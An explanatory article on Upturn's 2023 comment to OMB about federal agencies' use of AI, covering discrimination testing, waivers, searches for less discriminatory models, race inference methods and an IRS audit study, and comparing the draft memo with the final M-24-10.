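# Upturn's comments on the White House's draft 2023 memo on federal agency use of AI

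## What did OMB propose, and what did Upturn send in reply?

On 5 December 2023 Upturn, a US non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, sent the White House a 13-page comment on its draft memo about how federal agencies may use artificial intelligence. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote the draft and issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Upturn wrote mostly about discrimination: how agencies should test their AI systems for it, when an official could exempt a system from the tests, and how much of this work the public would see. The rules were short-lived. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind them in January 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. OMB then issued two new AI memos.

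### Where the draft came from

OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President. Its staff prepare the president's annual budget proposal, oversee the executive agencies, and help steer the president's policies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* (2023) explains. OMB also issues memoranda, which are written instructions to the heads of agencies about how to run them. These memos are not statutes and do not regulate private companies, and OMB can withdraw them later. *OMB Memoranda*, a federal reference page, lists two withdrawals from 2017.

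Section 104 of the AI in Government Act of 2020, which became law on 27 December 2020, required OMB's director to issue a memo on agency use of AI within 270 days, and to publish a draft for comment within 180 days. Among other things, the director had to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory impact on groups that federal nondiscrimination law protects. The draft was due in June 2021 but came more than two years late. In the meantime, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which requires most agencies to keep an AI use case inventory, a list of the ways they use AI, and publish it as far as the law allows.

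President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and gave OMB 150 days to finish its guidance on agencies' use of AI. He was more specific than Congress had been, directing OMB to require safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, including the assessment and mitigation of disparate impacts. OMB released its draft two days after the order. Agencies had by then identified more than 700 uses of AI, according to the White House's *OMB Releases Implementation Guidance Following President Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

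OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) posed eight questions. The first four covered the new AI officials, governance bodies, innovation and generative AI. The fifth was about which uses belonged on the draft's lists of presumptively risky AI, and the sixth was about whether the safeguards set the right baseline. The seventh covered materials that would help agencies write contracts, and the eighth covered what agencies should disclose in their inventories. Comments were due on 5 December, just under five weeks after the draft appeared. A few people asked for more time, but OMB declined. OMB's published response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), reports 208 submissions.

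One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using a system that broke the rules. The doubt has some basis, since Congress asked OMB in section 104 to recommend approaches and identify best practices, which reads as advisory. OMB replied that it was not relying on section 104 alone. It cited a clause in the 2022 Act that requires the director to address other concerns about privacy and the proper use and protection of government data and other information. It also cited its much older authority to set binding policy on federal information technology.

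### How the draft worked

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, issued the draft memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, under her name. It laid out steps for agencies to follow with each use of AI, starting with deciding whether the use was "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting" or neither. The draft exempted the intelligence agencies from this part and excluded national security systems altogether.

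A use of AI could count as rights-impacting in two ways. It could meet the definition, which covered AI whose output served as a basis for a decision or action with "a legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, on equal opportunities, or on access to critical resources and services. Or it could fall under one of eleven groups of purposes that Young presumed to be rights-impacting, including hiring, tenant screening, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. The presumption applied only if the AI controlled or meaningfully influenced the outcome. Each agency would have a Chief AI Officer, the official responsible for its use of AI, who could rebut the presumption by finding that a listed use did not meet the definition. The finding required a documented risk assessment of that particular system, and OMB had to be notified within 30 days.

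If a use counted as rights-impacting, the agency had to follow the draft's "minimum practices". Eight of these applied to both rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. For example, before using the AI, the agency had to write an impact assessment, test the AI in realistic conditions, and have an office that had not helped build the system review the results. After that, people had to review the AI at least once a year. Six more practices applied only to rights-impacting AI. They included notifying people harmed by an AI-influenced decision, providing a way to appeal and, where practicable, letting people opt out in favour of a human.

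The draft memo required agencies to meet the minimum practices by 1 August 2024 or stop using the AI until they did. The final memo was due in late March, which left agencies about four months to comply.

An agency that could not comply had two main options. It could ask OMB for an extension of limited length for a particular use, with a detailed justification, an account of interim safeguards and a plan for full compliance. Or the agency's own Chief AI Officer could waive a requirement by stating in writing, based on a risk assessment of the system, that meeting it would leave people's safety or rights at greater risk on the whole, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, although the officer had to reassess it if conditions changed significantly. The agency had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days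 but did not need OMB's consent.

Young gave no examples of either ground and did not define "critical agency operations". She also gave the Chief AI Officer a duty to promote AI's benefits inside the agency and to the public. The same officer could excuse AI from the safeguards without approval from anyone outside the agency.

Upturn also saw a gap in the section on minimum practices. Young had opened that section with an exception for cases where applicable law prevents an agency from applying the practices. Upturn took this to mean that an agency could cite such a law and keep using a non-compliant system without a waiver.

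### The provisions on discrimination

Section 5(c)(v)(A) to (C) of the draft contained the duties that mattered most to Upturn. Under paragraph (A), an agency had to assess whether its AI materially relied on information about a protected class, such as race or sex, in a way that could result in discrimination. It also had to look for proxies, which are data, such as a ZIP code, that can stand in for the protected trait. If the reliance led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, the agency had to stop using the information. It then had to test the AI for significant disparities in performance across demographic groups, and address those that could lead to discrimination or cause meaningful harm. The data also had to represent the communities that the AI would affect.

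Paragraph (B) required agencies to consult affected groups as far as practicable, and to consider dropping the system if the feedback was negative. Paragraph (C) required them to keep monitoring for discrimination after launch, to catch problems that arise when the system or its setting changes.

Young wrote that an agency "should not" use a tool if testing found a disparity that the agency could not adequately mitigate, but that it "must" discontinue the AI function if monitoring found discrimination after launch and mitigation failed. In government guidance, "should" normally marks a recommendation and "must" a requirement. Read literally, the duty to stop was weaker before anyone had been harmed than afterwards. Young may have intended the general rule, that agencies comply or stop using the AI, to remove that difference, but the wording was open to dispute.

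### Disparate impact

Paragraph (A) also used the term "disparate impacts", which comes from US civil rights law. A disparate impact occurs when a rule or system that appears neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm.

Suppose an agency uses a model to decide who gets a training grant, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. The model approves 600 applicants from group A and 420 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 42%, and the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The model falls below that threshold, and it could do so even if its developers never gave it anyone's race.

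A disparity of this kind is not yet illegal. In employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, courts work through three steps:

1. The challenger shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

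The Department of Housing and Urban Development uses a similar framework for housing, and reaffirmed that choice in 2023. Upturn quotes one of the department's reasons, which was that neither side has to prove a negative under this framework.

In the grant example, the agency would have to show at the second step that its model is good at picking people who finish their training. At the third step, a challenger might present another model that picks them equally well but approves 540 people from group B, raising the ratio to 0.90. In practice, a rejected applicant hardly ever sees the agency's model and can't build an alternative. Under the draft, the agency itself had to test for disparities and address them before using the system, without waiting for a lawsuit. Upturn wanted agencies to also search for models that work as well with smaller disparities.

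In the draft, Young asked agencies to test for disparities in the AI's "performance", which differs from its selection rate. The grant model could be right about 85% of applicants in both groups and still approve 60% of one and 42% of the other, so an agency that compared only accuracy would find no disparity. Upturn assumed the wider reading and wrote of differences in both performance and selection rate, but it did not ask OMB to change the word.

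### Upturn's comment

Upturn describes its work as research and advocacy on how technology and automation shape people's opportunities, particularly in historically disadvantaged communities. It had already argued for discrimination testing in credit, employment, housing and policing. The comment lists project director Logan Koepke and executive director Harlan Yu as contacts. Much of its technical argument comes from an October 2023 paper on less discriminatory algorithms that Koepke co-wrote.

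Upturn wrote that it was mainly answering questions 5 to 8, but most of the 13 pages address question 6, on the minimum practices, and question 8, on public information. Upturn welcomed the broad definition of rights-impacting AI but suggested no additions to the list of presumed uses. Its only point about contracts was that contractors must share the duty to test. Upturn mentioned policing once, in the list of fields above, and did not discuss public benefits.

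Upturn asked OMB to keep the duties to test for discrimination and mitigate disparate impact in the final memo. It also asked OMB to spell out what those duties require, including a way to collect or infer demographic data and a process for finding less discriminatory models. It wanted OMB to narrow the grounds on which Chief AI Officers could grant waivers. It also wanted OMB to require agencies to document their testing and publish an account of it, in the AI use case inventories or in another accessible form.

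The first of these defended text that OMB had already written. Upturn called the testing plan a "landmark effort" but worried that the rest of the memo would undo it. It warned that the exception "would swallow the rule" if officials took a broad view of what impeded critical operations.

In January 2024 Upturn and eight other organisations merged their requests into a five-page paper, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*. The other signatories were the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center for Justice, the Center for American Progress, Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Leadership Conference on Civil & Human Rights and the Legal Defense Fund. Their agenda was much wider than Upturn's, covering immigration and law enforcement agencies, federally funded programmes, procurement and outright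 bans on some uses. After each request the groups gave the page numbers of the comments it came from.

The CDT paper cited Upturn's comment three times, always in the part on discrimination guidance and waivers. The groups cited page 11 for the idea that civil rights offices should take part in waiver decisions, and pages 10 and 11 for a tighter waiver process. They cited pages 3 to 10 for guidance on bias, but their request was milder than Upturn's. They said OMB should "consider mandating" a search for less discriminatory algorithms, while Upturn had called the search a duty. On waivers, the groups went further than Upturn by asking for time limits, annual reviews and some practices that no official could waive. The paper also has a long part on transparency, but the groups drew that from other members' comments and never cited Upturn's last two pages, on documentation and publication.

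## Why did Upturn want agencies to search for less discriminatory models?

Upturn argued that for almost any prediction task, developers can build several models that are about equally accurate but can differ in how much they disadvantage a protected group. If an agency finds a disparate impact in its model, a similarly accurate model with a smaller disparity is therefore probably available, and the agency can't reasonably call the disparity necessary until someone has looked for an alternative. Upturn wanted the agency or its contractor to do the search, since they build the model and hold the data.

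*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim, Solon Barocas and Mingwei Hsu, makes the same argument at length. Koepke and Hsu worked at Upturn, so the article is not independent support for the comment. It limits the argument to employment, housing and credit, where civil rights statutes already prohibit unjustified disparate impacts, and calls the duty to search novel because no court had yet addressed it. Upturn applied the duty more widely, to federal agencies and contractors that use rights-impacting AI.

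### How equally accurate models can differ

Many models can do a task equally well but differ in their individual predictions or overall properties. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) gave this its name. It happens because equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. If the best achievable model is wrong about one person in a group of ten, there can be ten such models, each wrong about a different person.

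In the training-grant example, the agency's model approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 420 of 1,000 from group B. Suppose that 600 people in group A and 500 in group B would finish the training if they got a grant. An alternative model could treat group A identically and make the same number of mistakes about group B, but different ones:

| | Agency's model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
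| Group A: approved | 600 | 600 |
| Group A: mistakes | 150 | 150 |
| Group B: approved | 420 | 540 |
| Group B: approved but would not finish | 35 | 95 |
| Group B: rejected but would finish | 115 | 55 |
| Group B: mistakes | 150 | 150 |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The agency might object that the alternative awards 120 more grants and that only half of the extra recipients finish. Accuracy counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally, but an agency with a fixed budget may not. It could still look for a model that approves 520 people from group A and 500 from group B. That model could award 1,020 grants, as the original does, with the same number of each kind of mistake, and raise the ratio to 0.96. Group A would receive 80 fewer grants. Black and colleagues accept that each extra requirement of this kind leaves fewer models to choose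 from, but they expect many to remain.

Developers create this variety, even unintentionally, when they choose which data to use, which features to include, and what exactly to predict. A lender, for example, could produce three different models by defining default as 12, 16 or 20 weeks without payment. Each choice rules out models that the developer never sees. A developer who measures only accuracy would find the model with the smallest disparity only by chance.

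Black and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that meaningfully reduces the gap in selection rates while performing within a small margin of the original. They cite several successful searches. Amanda Coston and co-authors, working on a criminal risk tool, found models within 1% of the original's accuracy that cut the racial gap in selection rates by more than 10%. An independent monitor of the online lender Upstart found models that performed comparably and had less impact on Black borrowers. Success can also depend on how much searching is done. FairPlay, a company that tests lending models, found no suitable alternative in 100 searches for its clients but found some in 300.

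### From a better model to a duty to search

Upturn wanted agencies to search for a less discriminatory model before any lawsuit, instead of leaving the search to the challenger at the last step of the case. It argued that a system is hardly "justified" or "necessary" if reasonable efforts would turn up an equally accurate one with less disparate impact. It also cited older legal authorities that treated the availability of alternatives as part of the defendant's own justification. Black and colleagues concede that the cases are not entirely consistent.

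The practical argument is stronger, I think most readers would agree, than the reading of old cases.

Developers already compare candidate models while building a system, so they can add a disparity measure to the comparison with little extra work. Rejected applicants cannot compare the models themselves.

Upturn listed four processes that an agency would need, and said that an agency lacking any of them would fail the draft's minimum practices:

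1. Collect or infer the demographic data needed to analyse disparate impact.
2. Test the model for disparate impact before deployment and continue testing afterwards.
3. Search for less discriminatory models, both when developing a new system and after finding a disparity in an existing one.
4. Decide when to adopt an alternative, and put it into use.

The most likely obstacle was getting demographic data. Statutes stop some agencies from collecting or sharing such data, and other agencies have a norm against it or little experience with inferring it. Upturn wanted OMB to tell agencies to re-examine any of their own policies or habits that prevented this work, and to infer the data where they could not collect it.

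### How agencies infer race

Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) estimates the probability that someone belongs to a racial group from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. It starts with the group's share of the population and adjusts for each piece of information in turn.

Suppose that 12% of people are Black, so that the odds of a random person being Black are 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.136. Suppose also that a person's first name is four times as common among Black people as among others, that their surname is three times as common, and that Black people are twice as likely as others to live in their neighbourhood. The odds that this person is Black are then 0.136 × 4 × 3 × 2, or about 3.3, which is a probability of about 77%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that first name, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

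Several agencies already used BIFSG or BISG, an older version that doesn't use first names. According to Upturn, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to check non-mortgage lending for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used it when employers' records lacked data on race. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services had its own version for reporting on health plans. The Federal Trade Commission used these methods in research, and the Treasury had recently used BIFSG for the first time to analyse taxes by race.

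### The study of tax audits

Upturn's main example came from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not collect data on taxpayers' race. Upturn cited a working paper by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, and reported that the IRS could reduce racial disparities by predicting how much tax people had underpaid instead of whether they had underpaid at all. The researchers later revised that part of their analysis and published the final article in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

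In the July 2024 manuscript of their article, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. They used BIFSG to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black, then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method weights each taxpayer by that probability, so someone with a 77% probability counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. The other fits a straight line relating audits to the probability. Under certain conditions, the true gap lies between the two results. To check those conditions, they matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

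Researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. The lower estimate is based on audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The IRS selects these claimants for audit through a largely automated process that does not use race as an input.

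To find out why the gap arose, the researchers turned to the IRS's nearly 72,000 random audits for 2010 to 2014, and trained their own models on the subset that covered people claiming this credit. They then simulated different ways of choosing which claimants to audit, while holding the overall audit rate at its actual level of about 1.45%:

| How claimants are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, non-Black claimants |
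|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The racial disparity in audits depended on the type of underpayment the IRS looked for. In its main audit programme for these claimants, the IRS looks for people who claim too much in refundable credits, often because they list an ineligible child. Black claimants made that error more often. The largest total underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately non-Black.

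Upturn had highlighted the change from predicting the likelihood of underpayment to predicting its amount. Elzayn and colleagues found that this change lowered the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the model targeted total underpayment, but raised it when the model targeted overclaimed credits. Since the IRS focuses on overclaimed credits, they concluded that this choice did not explain the actual gap in audit rates.

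Looking for total underpayment would also raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these claimants costs the IRS about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other claimants, but the researchers estimated that the extra underpayment found would more than cover the cost.

The audit study is good evidence that an agency can test for disparities without collecting anyone's race. It is less direct evidence for model multiplicity, because the biggest improvement came from giving the model a different task. A smaller experiment in the manuscript supports Upturn's argument more directly. The researchers removed six features from their model of overclaimed credits and retrained it. At the actual audit rate, the retrained model performed about as well as the original and had a substantially smaller racial gap. However, the researchers had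 built this model themselves, and they cautioned that removing the same features might not work for the IRS's confidential model.

### Does a better model nearly always exist?

Upturn told OMB that there was "functionally no uncertainty" that less discriminatory models exist. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examined that claim mathematically. Barocas also co-wrote the article with Upturn's staff.

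Laufer and colleagues measured a model's usefulness as the share of suitable people it selects minus a penalty for the share of unsuitable people it selects. When two groups differ in how many members are suitable, a perfect model must select them at different rates. But the researchers derived a threshold of usefulness below which some other set of decisions is at least as useful and selects both groups at the same rate.

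Their formula can be applied to the training grants, with both kinds of error rate weighted equally. The agency's model selects 910 of the 1,100 people who would finish (82.7%) and 110 of the 900 who would not (12.2%), so its usefulness is 0.827 − 0.122 = 0.705. A perfect model would approve 600 people from group A and 500 from group B. Turning away 100 of the suitable people in group A would leave 500 approvals in each group and a usefulness of 1,000 / 1,100, or about 0.909. The agency's model is well below that figure, so it is possible to make more useful decisions while approving equal numbers from each group.

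An agency may not be able to find a model that makes those decisions, because the calculation uses knowledge of who would finish, which the agency lacks when it awards the grants. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, even with full information about the population. Finding a model close to it is feasible with that information, but real developers don't have it.

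They then tried simple searches on real data. They trained thousands of variants of a model by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. In each search, they picked the variant with the smallest disparity from up to 100 and tested it on held-back data. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, every search reduced the disparity on new data, with average reductions of 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Random forest models also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression models became less useful. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset where the disparity was already tiny, the searches produced no statistically significant reduction.

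These results support searching for less discriminatory models, but they don't guarantee that a search will find one. They also show why agencies need to test alternatives on fresh data. With enough freedom, someone can nearly always build a model that looks accurate and fair on the data at hand by fitting its quirks. Black and colleagues gave the same warning and recommended choosing a model whose disparity is also smaller on data the developers set aside.

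More recently, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists in a given case. The test assumes that none exists and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Regulators have only finite data, so a model that looks better in a sample may not be better in the population. The paper's definition of an alternative is stricter than Upturn's because the model must be at least as accurate for each group separately.

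### Errors in inferred race, and privacy

*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found that errors in inferred race made racial gaps in loan approval look 43% smaller than they were. The errors were also related to people's socioeconomic circumstances. The paper estimated that if regulators used self-identified race instead, lending to Black borrowers would increase, but lending would shift towards affluent areas.

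An agency that relies on one estimate could therefore approve a model it should have fixed, or choose an alternative that mainly helps people whose race the method predicts accurately. The tax researchers reduced the first risk by reporting a range and checking it against self-reported race. Upturn recommended inference without discussing these errors or asking OMB to require such checks.

Testing for bias also conflicts with data minimisation, the privacy principle that an organisation should collect and keep only the personal data it needs. Upturn warned that agencies might say they lacked the data to test, citing *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff*, a 2023 paper by Arushi Gupta and colleagues on this conflict in the US government. Upturn said agencies should look for safe ways to collect or infer the data unless a statute expressly prohibited it. Inferring people's race avoids having to ask them,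 but it still creates a sensitive record about them.

Agencies can limit who sees that record and what they use it for. In the tax study, Treasury economists handled the steps that required taxpayers' names and gave the rest of the team anonymised results. Black and colleagues want organisations to restrict unrelated uses of demographic data. They also favour using the data to test candidate models but not to train them. They believe this avoids the legal objection that the search itself treats people differently by race.

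### Would agencies have to prove a negative?

Critics of earlier proposals had objected that a defendant can't prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. Upturn replied that it was asking agencies only to take reasonable steps to search and to adopt what they found. It added that developers can search systematically for alternative models and compare them numerically, which is harder to do with, say, two interview policies. A developer who has never searched is unlikely to have found the least discriminatory model by chance.

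The reply works as long as the duty is to make an effort to find a less discriminatory model. An agency can't show that no better model exists, but it can show which models it tried, how it compared them and why it stopped. Experiments by Laufer and colleagues give a reason not to require more than effort. Developers who searched in good faith often rejected a model that later had the smallest disparity on new data, and penalising them for that would discourage them from searching.

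Much depends on what counts as a reasonable search. Black and colleagues would expect more effort where the disparity is severe, and would judge that effort against the cost of each step and the best practices in the field. They would also require organisations to justify the margin within which they treat two models as equally good, because a very narrow margin can rule out almost every alternative. Upturn's comment asked agencies to document their searches and to have a process for deciding when to adopt an alternative. It did not include Black and colleagues' standards, and it left agencies to decide how much accuracy or money to give up for a smaller disparity.

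## Which of Upturn's requests did the final memo accept?

The final memo, M-24-10, keeps the requirements to test AI for discrimination and mitigate any found. It also requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver. But it does not direct agencies to search for less discriminatory models or obtain missing demographic data, and it leaves the two general grounds for a waiver unchanged.

### Upturn's requests on waivers and records

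Upturn wanted to let an agency skip discrimination testing only if it found that a specific law prevented it from collecting the demographic data and explained in writing why no other way of testing would work. Upturn expected this to be rare, since agencies can often infer data they can't collect. An agency that relied on the draft's exception for applicable law would have to tell OMB exactly which provision was the obstacle. Without such a legal obstacle, an agency that couldn't test a system would have to stop using it.

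Later in the comment, Upturn tried to narrow the draft's two grounds for a waiver. One ground was that following a practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall. Upturn thought agencies should hardly ever be able to claim this about testing, documentation or monitoring, which exist to protect rights. It asked OMB to make Chief AI Officers describe how compliance would increase the risks. It also asked OMB to consider having the officers consult the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and their own agency's civil rights officials before granting a waiver on this ground.

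But an agency could plausibly make the claim about privacy, because testing can involve recording people's race. Upturn did not discuss this case.

The other ground for a waiver was "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Upturn asked for examples and suggested defining the phrase to mean that the practice would divert so much staff time and money that the agency risked failing in its core mission. In Upturn's view, agencies should expect to divert some staff, and that alone would not justify a waiver.

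These requests partly conflict. The suggested definition would let an agency waive testing as too disruptive in an extreme case, but the agency could not do so if the two conditions about data were the only way to avoid testing. Upturn did not say which rule should prevail.

Under the draft, agencies already had to document how they followed the minimum practices and be ready to report this to OMB. Upturn wanted the records to show how the agency tested for discrimination, searched for alternatives, and decided whether the system relied on proxies for a protected trait. If the agency had reduced a disparity, Upturn also wanted it to explain why it thought the reduction was enough. Upturn wanted agencies to publish this information, along with any waivers and the reasons for them. It argued that the draft required agencies to consult affected groups, and that these groups can't give useful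 feedback on choices they know nothing about.

### The draft and final memos compared

| Upturn's request | Draft | M-24-10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep testing and mitigation | Required | Required, with new wording | Kept |
| Search for less discriminatory models | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Not adopted |
| Collect or infer demographic data | No instruction | No instruction | Not adopted |
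| Name the law that prevents testing | Not required | Not required | Not adopted |
| Narrow the grounds for waivers | Two undefined grounds | Same two grounds, still undefined | Not adopted |
| Consult civil rights officials on waivers | Not required | Not required | Not adopted |
| Publish waivers and reasons | Waivers reported to OMB and in inventories | Yearly public summary of each waiver and its justification | Mostly met |
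| Document and publish testing | Records kept for OMB | Same, plus a recommendation to publish some records | Partly met |

### When an agency has to stop using a system

In the draft, Young wrote that agencies "should not" use an AI tool if they could not adequately mitigate a disparity. M-24-10 made this a narrower requirement. An agency must stop using the AI for decisions if it cannot adequately mitigate "any associated risk of unlawful discrimination against protected classes".

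The difference matters because a disparity can be legal. Suppose the agency in the training-grant example tries to reduce its model's disparity and fails. Under the draft, the agency should not use the model, but under M-24-10, its lawyers could argue that the risk of unlawful discrimination is small because the model is good at predicting who will finish the training and nobody has identified a workable alternative.

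An agency that has never searched for a less discriminatory alternative could make the same argument. Young adopted the duty to stop but not the duty to search. Whether a disparity is lawful can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, so a duty to stop that depends on lawfulness works much better when agencies must also search for one.

Some details support a broader reading of the final wording. Young referred to a risk of unlawful discrimination, so an agency does not need to be certain that it is breaking the law. She also kept the draft's separate rule for systems already in use, which does not contain the word "unlawful". It requires agencies to discontinue the AI if they find discrimination and cannot sufficiently mitigate it.

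The general rule in M-24-10 may go further still. Agencies had to follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI, and one of those practices was to mitigate disparities that "decrease equity as a result of the government's use of the AI". An agency that failed to mitigate even a legal disparity of this kind would arguably have to stop. But the agency could reply that Young's specific rule about when to stop covered only unlawful discrimination. In its response to the comments, OMB did not explain the change.

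Young also dropped the draft's requirement that agencies stop using information about a protected class, or proxies for it, when relying on it led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. In M-24-10, she required agencies to document when their data contained information about a protected class, and recommended that they assess and document whether the model could use proxies. This came closer to the documentation Upturn wanted.

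Scholars and former officials linked to Stanford RegLab (2023), writing as individuals, proposed a different test, under which agencies could use AI if its disparate impact was smaller than that of the existing process. If caseworkers had previously awarded the training grants with a ratio of 0.60, the agency could adopt the model with a ratio of 0.70. Upturn would still ask whether the agency could find the model with a ratio of 0.90. An agency can apply both tests by replacing a worse process now and continuing to look for a better model. Young did not add the comparison with existing practice to the rules on disparities.

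The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, wanted fewer systems to face these rules. *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023) proposed applying the extra practices for rights-impacting AI only to high-risk systems, and only where an impact assessment had pointed to negative effects. SIIA argued that agencies had limited staff and money and that the general practices gave enough protection. But an agency may not know about a disparity until it has compared demographic groups, which was one of the extra practices.

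Young kept the testing requirement for all rights-impacting AI but narrowed the definition of that term, so fewer systems would need testing. The final memo required the AI's output to be "a principal basis" for a decision or action concerning a specific individual or entity, while the draft had required only "a basis". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and SIIA had called the draft definition too broad, and the RegLab group had wanted it narrower for government benefits.

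### Performance and selection rates

Both versions told agencies to look for significant disparities in an AI's "performance" across demographic groups, so an agency could still overlook a gap in selection rates. In M-24-10, Young added examples of performance: "accuracy, precision, reliability in predicting outcomes". They make the problem worse, as the training-grant model shows:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
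|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: applicants the model is right about | 85% | 85% |
| Precision: approved applicants who would finish | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Applicants who would finish and get a grant, as a share of all who would finish | 87.5% | 77% |
| Selection rate: applicants approved | 60% | 42% |

An agency that checked only accuracy and precision would find nothing wrong for group B, even though the model rejects more of the group's capable applicants and approves far fewer of its members overall. Precision is higher for group B partly because the model is stricter with that group. When a model approves only a group's most promising applicants, a larger share of those it approves will succeed.

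Young's examples were not a complete list, so agencies could also compare selection rates. They had some reason to, because she did not mention performance in the requirement to mitigate disparities that decrease equity. But she had removed the draft's heading, "Assessing and mitigating disparate impacts", the clearest sign that she meant outcomes as well as errors. OMB did not discuss the wording in its response.

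### Demographic data and the search for alternatives

Some commenters warned OMB that agencies would struggle to get the demographic data for the tests, partly because of the steps the Paperwork Reduction Act requires before an agency can collect information from the public. Others did not want agencies to collect and store more of it, citing data minimisation and the danger that agencies would use it for other purposes. OMB wrote that it had adjusted the memo to focus on what agencies could do with "data to which they have ready access". It treated proposals to change its guidance on the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Privacy Act as outside the memo's scope.

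M-24-10's rules on discrimination do not contain the words "ready access." Young told agencies to assess whether performance differed across demographic groups. An agency with no racial data could conclude that it must obtain or infer some, or it could cite OMB's response and test only for the traits already in its files.

The phrase does not clearly rule out inference either. The IRS surely has ready access to the names and addresses used in BIFSG. But the first example in OMB's response was documenting the use of data that already contains information about a protected class, and an agency that did not want to infer anything could cite that example. The explicit instruction Upturn requested would have removed the ambiguity.

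CDT (2023) supported Upturn on this point in its own comment. It cited a review in which 21 of 25 agencies said a lack of demographic data was a barrier to their equity plans. It also quoted testimony collected by GAO that some employees preferred not to know about bias because they thought ignorance was legally safer. That is a reason to doubt that agencies will obtain the data unless they are told to.

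CDT asked OMB for advice on when to infer demographic data, but warned that there may be strong reasons not to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation. It wanted agencies that lacked this data to look for obvious proxies by hand or use qualitative analysis to identify likely harms.

The RegLab group also wanted agencies to have secure access to demographic data for these tests, though it favoured lighter rules elsewhere. One of its members, Daniel Ho, had co-written the tax-audit study. The Center for American Progress (2023), which agreed with Upturn on waivers, wanted OMB to tell agencies to collect only strictly required information. An agency could satisfy both groups by treating data for discrimination testing as required, but it could also use the Center's rule to justify collecting no demographic data.

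OMB's response did not mention Upturn's central request, the search for less discriminatory models, or give a reason for leaving it out. CDT had also suggested requiring agencies or their vendors to search for such models, and said a vendor might have to prove that it had done so. But CDT relied on the article that Upturn's staff had co-written, so its support adds little independent evidence that the search would work.

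M-24-10 still allowed an agency to search for alternative models, and the duty to mitigate disparities gave it a reason to. But the agency could also respond to disparities by adjusting the existing model or adding human review, without building another model.

Searching is harder when an agency buys its AI. If an agency could not see a vendor's code, model or data, Young told it to test the system in other ways, such as sending it queries or giving the vendor test data to run. Such tests can reveal a disparity, but they do not let the agency train other versions of the model. Upturn wanted contractors to share the duty to search. SIIA wanted the organisation using a system to be responsible for assessing and monitoring it, because it is closer to how people will use the system.

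### Waivers

The clearest improvement in M-24-10 was on publishing waivers. In the draft, agencies had to report waivers to OMB and describe them in their AI use case inventories, which have a public version. In the final memo, Young required agencies to certify each year that their waivers were still valid and to publish a summary of each one with its justification. Agencies with no waivers had to say so publicly. These duties applied as far as law and government-wide policy allowed.

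Chief AI Officers also had to keep a central record of waivers and could not delegate the decision to grant them. Young deleted the sentence in the draft that let a waiver last for as long as the agency used the AI, but she did not replace it with an expiry date, so an agency could keep certifying the same waiver every year. The first certifications were due on 1 December 2024. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* replaced M-24-10 before a second round was due.

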